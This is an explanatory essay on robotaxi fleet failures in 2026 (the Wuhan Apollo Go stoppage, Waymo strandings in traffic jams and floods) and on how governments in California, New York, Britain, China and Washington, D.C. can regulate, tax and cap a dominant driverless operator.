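On the evening of March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That may have been a large part of the fleet, which had just over 400 cars in mid-2024.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of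 the stopped cars.

The police called it a "system failure". On April 1 they were still investigating, and Baidu had not yet commented. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the connection between the cars and Baidu's servers had probably broken, because so many cars were unlikely to develop separate driving faults at once. The recorded message fits that explanation, but neither the message nor Zhu's reasoning confirms the cause. Chinese authorities later paused new robotaxi permits.

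If Zhu is right, the fleets in Wuhan and San Francisco failed in different ways. San Francisco's support desk could not keep up with the cars contacting it. In Wuhan, the cars could not reach support, so hiring more staff would not have helped.

### Empty batteries and flooded streets

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck near San Francisco's Presidio in traffic after the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

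Recalling cars when their batteries reach a minimum level works only if they can still get to the depot. In gridlock they can't, and cars sent to the same event may run low at about the same time. Without improving its driving software, an operator could reduce the risk by sending only well-charged cars to a large event or by keeping most of the fleet away from it.

Flooding has repeatedly caused problems for Waymo. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove into floodwater around the country, and it restricted service in severe weather, according to Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*. Waymo's cars still got stuck when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on November 18. One blocked the junction of Oak and Cole streets in San Francisco, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m. and had not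 resumed it four hours later, according to the Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams.

The company acted earlier the next time. On Sunday, November 22, it announced that it would pause all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. the following morning, before a week of forecast storms and very high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing before a storm keeps the cars from blocking flooded streets, but it also removes every robotaxi at once, as the Los Angeles suspension did during the 2025 protests.

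### Where a car should stop

A car that loses its connection, or gets no answer, can stop in its lane, pull over or keep driving. Stopping in the lane is the simplest because it requires no free space or difficult maneuver, and it may be the only safe choice if the sensors fail. But it leaves passengers in moving traffic, as in Wuhan, and blocks everyone behind. Smith argues that the engineering standard for driving automation is too lenient about such stops. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he writes, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system depends on a person to take over.

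Pulling over avoids most of these problems. Waymo says that its cars can do it when they lose contact with remote assistance, and Zhu thinks Apollo Go's cars should have done it. San Francisco's cars apparently had no such fallback when the connection was good but the answer was slow, so they waited at the junction. A rule that cars look for a place to pull over after waiting a minute would have covered this case.

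A time limit would not always work. Pulling over requires a free space and a way to reach it, and a car in gridlock or on a bridge may have neither. Hundreds of cars pulling over at once would also compete for a limited number of gaps between parked cars. Waymo has built a tool that lets trained staff move a car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour if it has stopped next to the shoulder. As of February 2026, they had never used it outside training.

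Cars that keep driving cause the least obstruction, and Waymo's new approach to blackouts is a move towards this. But a car without human advice might make a wrong decision at speed, and a mistaken crossing can kill someone, whereas a mistaken stop usually just delays other people. Asking a person is not always safer, though. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

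The best response depends on what has failed. A car whose sensors and software work normally could finish its trip without a connection and then park, provided it has a recent map and knows which streets to avoid. A car with faulty sensors should stop as soon as it can. Cars in a fleet also need to wait different lengths of time before they act, or they will all start looking for a place to stop at once.

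### Deliberate attacks

The shared systems that can fail by accident are also a single target for attackers. Someone who broke into an operator's central systems might affect thousands of cars, whereas tampering with a privately owned car usually affects only that car.

Operators limit what remote staff can do partly for this reason. Waymo encrypts the traffic between its cars and its support systems, allows workers to do only the tasks they have passed a test for, and moves work to another site if one of its four centers fails. Its cars can reject advice that their software rates as unsafe. Aurora says that nobody, inside the company or out, can steer its trucks remotely. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which makes it more important to control who has access.

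These protections mainly prevent an outsider from steering a car into something. They do less to prevent interruptions to the service, and an attacker who only wanted to block streets would not need to control the steering. Neither Waymo nor the police in Wuhan blamed an attack for the stoppages described here. Cars that could park themselves safely without a connection would reduce the damage from both attacks and accidental outages.

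### Fewer crashes and larger failures

None of this contradicts the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. In its letter to Markey, the company reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 88% fewer in San Francisco alone. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and serious crashes are rare enough that a few more or fewer would change the percentages. But the revised New York study, whose sponsor campaigns for less driving, also found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes.

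A crash rate averages over every mile, so a single bad day barely affects it. Waymo drove about half a million miles a day in early 2026, or roughly 0.4% of the 127 million miles. If its cars had crashed ten times as often as usual on one such day, the overall rate would have risen by less than 4%. Most of the harm on December 20 would not appear in the rate at all, because a 40-minute ambulance delay does not count as a crash. The city did not report whether that delay injured anyone.

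A fleet's driving record is also a weaker guide to shared faults than to ordinary driving. A software fault that causes a crash every ten million miles should show up in 127 million miles of driving, but the record may contain no sign of a fault that appears only during an earthquake or arrives in next month's update. Waymo tests each software release before using it, but a mistake can still reach the road in several cars at once, as it did with the three cars in the November construction zone.

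Pausing a fleet also carries a safety risk. If robotaxis have about a tenth as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers, riders who switch to human drivers during a pause face a higher risk on each trip. In a flood or a blackout, that extra risk is probably smaller than the risk that robotaxis left running would block an ambulance. For a minor fault that affects a few cars, keeping the rest on the road may be safer.

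## How governments can regulate a dominant operator

An operator that stalls its whole fleet or overcharges a city answers to whichever government licenses it, and that is seldom the city itself.

### Who decides in California

California splits the licensing of self-driving fleets between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive without a person inside, and on which roads. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may charge passengers. To charge passengers, an operator must hold the DMV permit, insure its cars, and write a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how riders reach support staff and what happens if a hostile person approaches the car. Neither agency sets fares or tells operators which neighborhoods to serve.

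On August 14, 2026, the commission approved Waymo's largest expansion so far. It covers 18 counties from Sonoma to San Diego (Electrek, *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties*, 2026). Waymo does not plan to open everywhere at once and is focusing first on San Diego (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026).

San Diego's public transit agency had objected because it feared that stalled Waymos would block its buses and trolley tracks, as they had in the San Francisco blackout. It also expected Waymo to harm the taxi trade, which it regulates, and argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains why these objections did not count. Commission staff could consider only whether Waymo's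 safety plan was complete. The DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely, and local control and competition with taxis belong in a separate rulemaking, which is still open. The commission had refused to give cities a veto in an earlier decision.

Objections from local governments failed in the same way in 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) approved Waymo's expansion six weeks after the company applied, despite protests from Los Angeles's transportation department, San Mateo County, the city of South San Francisco and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

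The 2026 review took more than six months. Staff used some of that time to ask Waymo how it protects riders during a major disruption. They found the answer "responsive", but they had no standard to measure it against.

California cities still control zoning, curbs and their own parking lots, and they can go to court. Santa Monica has used these powers against noisy depots. These powers let a city bargain with an operator over land, but not over the size of its fleet or its fares.

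### New York, Britain and China

New York State still requires a person in the driver's seat, and Governor Hochul dropped her plan to change that rule outside New York City. Even if the state changed the rule, an operator in the city would still need a city permit for tests and a city license for every car for hire. In 2025 the city let Waymo test up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, each with an employee behind the wheel.

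Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local authorities the kind of veto that California refused. The national government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself and holds a named company responsible for it. A separate passenger permit allows that company to carry paying riders without complying with taxi or bus law. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire car, the permit needs the consent of the local authority that licenses those trades, which in London is Transport for London. In 2025 ministers said they would open the permits to pilot services in spring 2026 and bring the rest of the Act into force in late 2027. Baidu plans to start carrying the public in London in 2027. An operator that wants to cover a large English urban area outside London may need the consent of several councils, each of which could make different demands.

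In China the national government can stop the whole industry from expanding. After the Wuhan stoppage, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies suspended new permits for driverless cars and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. The freeze also applied to Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not failed.

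*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on July 23 that China was authorizing robotaxis again after a pause. That month, the driving-software company Momenta received a test license in Shenzhen (Tessier, *Robotaxis en Chine*, 2026). In October, the carmaker Xpeng won permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, a stage that operators normally pass through before full commercial approval (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026).

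Wuhan was without Apollo Go for about four months. In early August the cars returned to three districts, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes these as suburban areas away from the busiest streets and says some riders there waited a long time without getting a car. A city official had promised in April to publish the investigation's findings. By early September Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs, so people in Wuhan could not tell whether the fleet was any safer than before.

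### What the US government controls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, governs vehicle design and can order recalls. States license drivers, register cars and enforce traffic law. The Transportation Department's September 2026 national strategy does not change that division of responsibility, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announces the first federal standards for how competently an automated car must drive, but these are still only planned.

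Congress has passed no law on driverless cars. The main proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would stop states and cities from banning driverless passenger cars. Earlier versions failed in 2017 and 2021 (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). House leaders left the new one out of the highway funding bill that cleared committee in the spring. In August, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged it unlikely to pass in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. In October, Aued (2026), in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*, described cities and states as filling the gap in federal law.

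In a July letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went beyond the strategy by asking for mandatory safety management systems for operators and a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws. Such a program could let an operator into New York over the state's objection.

### Permits and fleet caps

The permit is the strongest tool, because a company cannot operate without one. In October 2023, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The department also said that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped its cars nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the service a little over a year later. The suspension also left Waymo without its main rival in San Francisco.

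Suspending an operator becomes harder as its fleet grows. Cruise had a few hundred cars, and few San Franciscans needed them to get to work. If one operator carried most of a city's riders, a suspension would hurt them too, and the operator would know it. Narrower penalties are easier to carry out. In November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on ordinary streets.

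One such limit is a cap on the number of cars. The most detailed attempt at a cap came from Washington, D.C., where the council has powers like a state's. The Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Councilmember Charles Allen and two colleagues, would have let each operator run up to 200 cars until January 2028. After that, an operator could have added cars if the city approved its plan for parking them, limiting miles driven without passengers and serving all eight wards.

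Supporters of the bill thought a cap of 200 cars was too low. Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* asked for at least 600, with clear thresholds for further growth. The newsletter imajority argued that a low cap could increase empty driving, because a few cars spread over a whole city travel farther to each rider. The pick-up formula supports this, but the effect is small. With a third of the cars free, the average drive to a rider in the District would be about 0.6 miles with 200 cars and 0.35 with 600. A fleet like Waymo's drives nearly four empty miles per ride, so the extra quarter of a mile would make little difference, and 200 cars would still drive far fewer miles in total than 600.

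Caps can also protect the first operator to arrive. New York limited its taxis for decades by issuing a fixed number of permits, called medallions, and by 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. The city had wanted fewer taxis on the street, but much of the benefit went to people who already owned medallions. A single citywide cap on robotaxis would have the same flaw, since the first operator could fill it. The District's cap applied to each operator separately, which would have kept the leader small while others caught up.

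The bill failed on November 12, 2026, in the council committee that Allen chairs (Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Operators had supported the bill overall but disliked its cap, its tax and its temporary ban on paid rides. Holland & Knight (2026) reported after a July hearing that unions and ride-hailing drivers opposed it over safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers. The District therefore still requires a person in every self-driving car.

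### Duties to report

Almost everything known about Waymo's empty miles comes from California's reporting rule. Without it, outsiders could not have seen that the occupied share of miles stopped rising in 2025 or fell in the summer of 2026. The public versions of the reports omit much of what a city would want, such as trips by neighborhood and the places where cars stalled. Operators say this information would help competitors, and courts have sometimes agreed. In 2022 a California judge sided with Waymo after it sued to stop the DMV from releasing parts of its permit application.

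New York's experience suggests that publishing trip data does not damage an operator's business. Since 2019 the city has published a record of every Uber and Lyft trip, with the pick-up and drop-off zones, times, distance, fare and driver's pay, and both companies still compete there. The records use about 260 zones instead of addresses, which reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it. The city used similar data to write its minimum pay rule for drivers.

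Regulators can see more of an operator's data than the public can, but only the data they have asked for. If a city suspects an operator of routing its cars to slow other drivers, it can't confirm this from traffic counts alone, because it would also have to know the operator's goal. A rule requiring the operator to report how many of its cars used each road in each hour would supply the missing figures and cost the operator little, because it already records every car's position.

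Regulators also need rules precise enough to enforce. The District's bill would have required operators to explain how they would minimize empty driving. Sierra Club's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit* (2026) objected that the bill never defined "minimize", so nobody could show that an operator had failed. A numerical limit, such as 45% empty miles in any quarter, would fix that. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's California fleet would have exceeded that limit between July and September.

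### Emergency and continuity rules

AB 1777, the 2024 California law behind the rule that a person must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, took effect in July 2026. It also requires a voice link in each car so that a firefighter beside it can speak to the operator's staff. When an emergency official tells an operator to keep its cars out of an area, the operator has two minutes to direct the cars away. At the March hearing on the blackout, Waymo had declined to commit to something similar.

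The law also lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In September 2025, before they had this power, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, but the notice carries no fine. The District's bill would have gone further by treating the operator as the driver and sending it the ticket.

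These duties would have helped the dispatchers whom Waymo kept on hold during the blackout. They don't keep cars from stalling or running out of charge. Cars stalled in Waymo's Fourth of July jam three days after the law took effect. The public also can't judge whether operators meet the 30-second limit unless the state publishes their answer times.

Continuity rules try to prevent stoppages. The District of Columbia's bill would have required applicants to submit a plan explaining how their cars would cope with power cuts, network failures and extreme weather. It would not have required a backup power system, although Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026) says it would have. The city could have refused a permit only if the application was incomplete, the company had a poor standing in the testing program, or its cars posed a greater risk of injury than an average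 human driver, so a weak plan would probably have passed. Even a backup power requirement would not have cleared the queue of cars waiting for confirmation in San Francisco.

A rule about results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A regulator could limit how long a car may block a traffic lane, or require an operator to show in a drill that its cars can park themselves when the servers go down. So far the federal government has mostly written letters. NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 about how their cars behave around emergency crews, and later that month Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require the agency to set minimum standards (Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

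### What robotaxis would owe for roads and parking

Fuel taxes help fund American roads, but operators pay none on electric robotaxis. In an article for the Eno Center for Transportation, Abdelhalim estimates that if Waymo had used gasoline SUVs for the 66.7 million miles its cars drove in California in 2025, it would have paid over $2.7 million in fuel taxes. He also estimates that parking the cars for the 3.5 million hours they spent between rides would have cost $17 million to $27 million at downtown rates.

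The arithmetic behind the fuel figure is correct. At the 22 miles per gallon he assumes, the cars would have burned about 3 million gallons, and combined federal and California taxes come to roughly 89 cents a gallon. But many ride-hailing drivers use hybrids, and at 50 miles per gallon the tax total falls to about $1.2 million. California also charges electric cars an annual fee of around $120, or about $170,000 for the 1,429 cars he counts. The taxes lost to the state also depend on what riders would have done otherwise. If they had all driven themselves in the SUVs he assumes, they would have covered only the occupied miles and paid about $1.5 million in fuel taxes.

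The parking estimate is much less certain. It works out to $4.86 to $7.71 for every waiting hour, as if each car had spent all that time in a paid downtown space. Most of Waymo's service area is outside downtown, and many of its streets have free parking. The cars also stood still for only about 58% of their waiting time, some of it in lots that Waymo pays for. If a quarter of that standing time was at metered spaces, the charges would be about $2.5 million to $3.9 million. The quarter is a guess, but even if all the standing time had been at meters, the low estimate would fall from $17 million to about $10 million.

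Abdelhalim's conclusion does not depend on the larger figure. He wants a fee per mile for commercial fleets instead of the flat annual fee on all electric cars in the House highway bill. A flat fee costs a fleet very little per mile. At $120 a year, it works out to 1 cent a mile for a household that drives 12,000 miles, but about a quarter of a cent for a Waymo that drives 46,675 miles.

### Fees on miles, curbs and congestion

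A fee can raise money for the roads or change how the cars drive, and its design decides how much it does of each. The District's bill set a tax of 15 cents on every mile, to be divided between public transit and support for displaced drivers. Business groups wanted a fee per trip instead. The table compares the two with a fee on empty miles only, for Waymo's average California ride last summer, which had 4.25 occupied miles and about 3.9 empty ones:

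| Fee | Paid on the average ride | Saved by cutting one empty mile | Paid on a 2-mile ride with the same empty miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents on every mile | $1.22 | 15 cents | $0.89 |
| 31 cents on empty miles | $1.22 | 31 cents | $1.22 |
| $1.22 per ride | $1.22 | nothing | $1.22 |

At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs a robotaxi operator about 7 cents a mile, so even the 15-cent tax would triple the cost of a needless mile. A fee charged only on empty miles gives the strongest incentive to avoid them, but the operator can also reduce what it owes by leaving cars at the curb or avoiding trips to places where few riders need a pickup. A city that chose this fee would also need to charge for curb use and require the operator to serve those trips.

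imajority points out that operators would probably have owed the District's existing 6% tax on ride-hailing revenue as well as the proposed tax. In its example of a 5-mile, $15 ride with Waymo's usual empty miles, the two taxes come to about $2.24, or 15% of the fare. The bill would also have charged $6 million in application and permit fees for three years, a fixed amount that costs small operators more per ride. At 20 rides per car per day, the fees would add $1.37 a ride for a fleet of 200 cars and 14 cents for a fleet of 2,000.

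The mileage tax also raised a question of fairness because it would not have applied to human-driven Ubers, which take up as much road as robotaxis and also drive many miles empty. The Institute for Progress asked the council to tax both alike. The tax in Allen's bill was partly meant to compensate for what drivers and transit would lose, which is a reason to charge only robotaxis, but one unrelated to traffic.

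Existing road charges mostly don't cover the miles cars drive without passengers. Since 2020, San Francisco has taxed ride-hailing fares, including driverless ones, at 3.25% for a rider traveling alone. In New York's congestion zone, which opened in January 2025, drivers of private cars pay $9 to enter at busy times, and passengers in app-booked cars pay $1.50 a trip. Traffic entering the zone fell by about 11% in the first year, according to the agency that runs it. But an empty ride-hailing car can circle the zone all afternoon without charge, because the fee applies only when someone is riding. If robotaxis replace much of the private traffic, New York would need to charge them by time or distance.

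A competing ballot measure can also block a fee. In November 2024 a majority of San Francisco voters approved a new tax on ride-hailing and driverless car companies to pay for Muni. It never took effect because a business tax measure on the same ballot won more votes and contained a clause canceling the tax.

### Fare limits and service duties

A fare cap helps riders only if the regulator sets it between the operator's cost and the monopoly fare. In the earlier example, where a ride cost $6 and a monopolist charged $13, a $10 cap would add 15 rides an hour, but a $5 cap would end the service. The regulator therefore has to know the operator's cost, and with robotaxis most of the dispute would be about software costs. A company that spends $1 billion a year on driving software for many cities can defend assigning either a large share of it or very little to San Francisco.

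India's 2025 guidelines limit ride-hailing fares at busy times to twice the base fare, up from one and a half times before. A similar limit on a robotaxi service would reduce the number of rides only slightly, because higher fares bring out few extra cars, but riders would wait longer at busy times. An operator under a fare limit can also save money by running fewer cars, so a city that limits fares has to limit waiting times too.

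Service duties are common for taxis, but their record is mixed. Taxi drivers in Los Angeles may not refuse passengers because of race, yet Brown found that Black riders there waited longer for taxis than white riders did. The city could not watch every dispatch, whereas a robotaxi operator's dispatcher records every request, so a duty would be easier to check. New York sets a measurable duty for ride-hailing companies, which must make accessible vehicles available to wheelchair users within set waiting times.

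The District's bill promised riders in all eight wards "equitable access" but set no maximum waiting time. At the July hearing, according to Eno's update, some disabled witnesses welcomed robotaxis because human drivers refuse guide dogs, while others feared that without explicit requirements the new service would be as inaccessible as the old one. A useful rule would require, for example, that nine in ten requests in every ward get a car within ten minutes. It would also need to count people who opened the app and saw no cars, because otherwise an operator could meet the target by refusing to offer rides.

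In a Manhattan simulation, Kügler and colleagues found that such a duty costs the operator money. A dominant operator could afford this more easily than a new one with a few dozen cars, which is a reason to apply the duty only to operators above a certain size.

### Competition law and open booking

American law allows a company to dominate a market but forbids it from winning or keeping that position by excluding rivals, for example through exclusive contracts that shut competitors out of a large part of the market. Waymo's 15% share of San Francisco ride-hailing would not be enough to support a case under this rule. A share of 50% or 75% might be, depending on whether a court counted private cars and buses as competition.

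An authority can still act after a merger. When Grab bought Uber's Southeast Asian business in 2018, Singapore's competition commission fined the two companies S$13 million. It ordered Grab to end exclusive arrangements with drivers and taxi fleets, and to keep its old pricing method until the market was competitive again. The Indonesian company Gojek entered a few months later. Gojek could recruit drivers who were already working for Grab, but a rival to a dominant robotaxi fleet would have to bring its own cars, so an order against exclusive contracts would help it less.

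Open booking would require an operator to let other apps sell its rides. At the District's hearing, Uber and Lyft asked for a clause that would explicitly allow driverless cars on their networks, which Waymo and Tesla considered unnecessary. Each side's position served its own interests, since an app that offers every fleet is strongest when no fleet can refuse it, and a company with its own app prefers to choose whether others sell its rides. If regulators forced Waymo to offer its rides through Uber, Uber's app could become dominant in place of Waymo's fleet.

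A government could require a dominant operator to let other apps sell its rides. Finland passed a similar law in 2018, which made transport companies open their ticket sales to other sellers. The best-known company to build a business on this, the maker of the Whim app, went bankrupt in 2024. The law gave Whim access to the tickets but did not guarantee it a margin on them. An operator can also technically comply while sending the nearest cars to riders who book on its own app, so a regulator would have to compare waiting times between the apps.

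Providing land may be a simpler way to help competitors. Depot sites near the city center are hard to find, and an established operator may already have the good ones. A city that owns garages can lease them to several operators on the same terms, as Santa Monica could if it accepts tenants besides Zoox.

### Franchises, utilities and public ownership

If one fleet is cheapest for a city, companies can compete for the right to run it. The city specifies the fares, waiting times and emergency standards, and the best bidder gets the franchise for a fixed number of years. London buys its bus services this way, route by route, and sets the fares itself. Greater Manchester finished moving its buses to the same system in January 2025.

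Franchising is weakest when the contract ends or the operator fails. The British government took over the East Coast railway line in 2009 and again in 2018 because the companies running it could not pay what they had bid. Trains kept running because the staff, the track and the trains all stayed. A city that took over a robotaxi fleet would get cars that cannot move without the developer's software. It could require the outgoing operator to keep supporting the cars for a year or two, but a bankrupt company might be unable to. If the city were split into two or three franchises, another operator could step in, though cars would drive empty a little more.

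Utility regulation leaves the company in place permanently and sets its prices. The California Public Utilities Commission does this for the utility PG&E, letting it recover its costs and earn a set return on its investment. Economists have known since the 1960s that this rewards a company for investing too much, and a robotaxi operator paid this way would have a reason to buy more cars than the city needs. The method also suits a business whose technology is well understood and changes slowly. Regulators would struggle to say what a ride should cost when the price of a car may halve within a few years.

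Public ownership would let a city choose the dispatcher's goal, for example by accepting lower profit in exchange for better coverage. At $100,000 a car, the 6,000 cars that could replace San Francisco's ride-hailing would cost $600 million, and the city would have to replace them about every five years. The city would still depend on a private developer for the self-driving technology. PostBus, the Swiss state-owned bus company, depends on Baidu in this way and began testing its cars on public roads in June 2026.

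A city could instead own only the dispatcher, a public booking system that assigns rides to private fleets, much as Séjourné and colleagues suggested for reducing empty trips. The city would keep the records of riders and demand if a fleet left. No large city has tried this with robotaxis, and a public dispatcher could fail as easily as a private one.

### Acting early or waiting

Operators and their supporters say that local rules delay a safer way to travel. The 29 groups and people who wrote in favor of Waymo's expansion included Mothers Against Drunk Driving, several organizations of blind people and two bicycle coalitions. R Street Institute's opinion piece *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026) criticizes the state's slow permits. In 2025, Duffy argued for a single federal rule, saying "we don't want 50 states with 50 standards" (quoted in AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New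 Automated Vehicle Framework*). The state highway officials who publish that journal reply that states and cities should keep important parts of road safety regulation.

Delaying self-driving cars means giving up some safety benefit, and how much depends on the size of the fleet. Two hundred cars driven as much as Waymo's in California would cover about 9 million miles a year, roughly half of them with riders. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers have about one serious crash every five million miles, so the fleet might prevent about one a year. Ten thousand cars might prevent dozens, if their riders would otherwise have been driven by people. A small cap for a year or two therefore gives up little safety, but a permanent ban gives up a lot.

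Supporters are also right that no operator dominates a large American city yet. Writing rules for a monopoly before one exists can help create it, as the District's $6 million in fees might have done.

Critics answer that a city loses bargaining power as it comes to depend on a fleet. Austin's experience with Uber and Lyft supports them. The companies left in 2016 rather than accept the city's driver checks, and returned the next year after the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules. In California, Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent more than $200 million on a 2020 ballot measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees.

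In New York, Uber defeated a proposed limit on its cars in 2015 with a campaign aimed at its riders. Three years later, when ride-hailing was far larger, the city still imposed a limit and a minimum wage for drivers, and Uber stayed. New York had the legal power to act and a market that no ride-hailing company would abandon. San Diego lacks that legal power, and companies would probably be more willing to leave its market.

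Both sides could accept rules that take effect only when an operator reaches a certain size. A city or state would write the fare, service and continuity duties now and apply them once one company provided, say, 40% of the rides people book by app. Small operators would face only the safety rules, and a growing company would know in advance which duties it would take on. The government would need complete ride counts to apply the threshold, and it would have to decide whether a Waymo ride booked through Uber counts toward Waymo or Uber.
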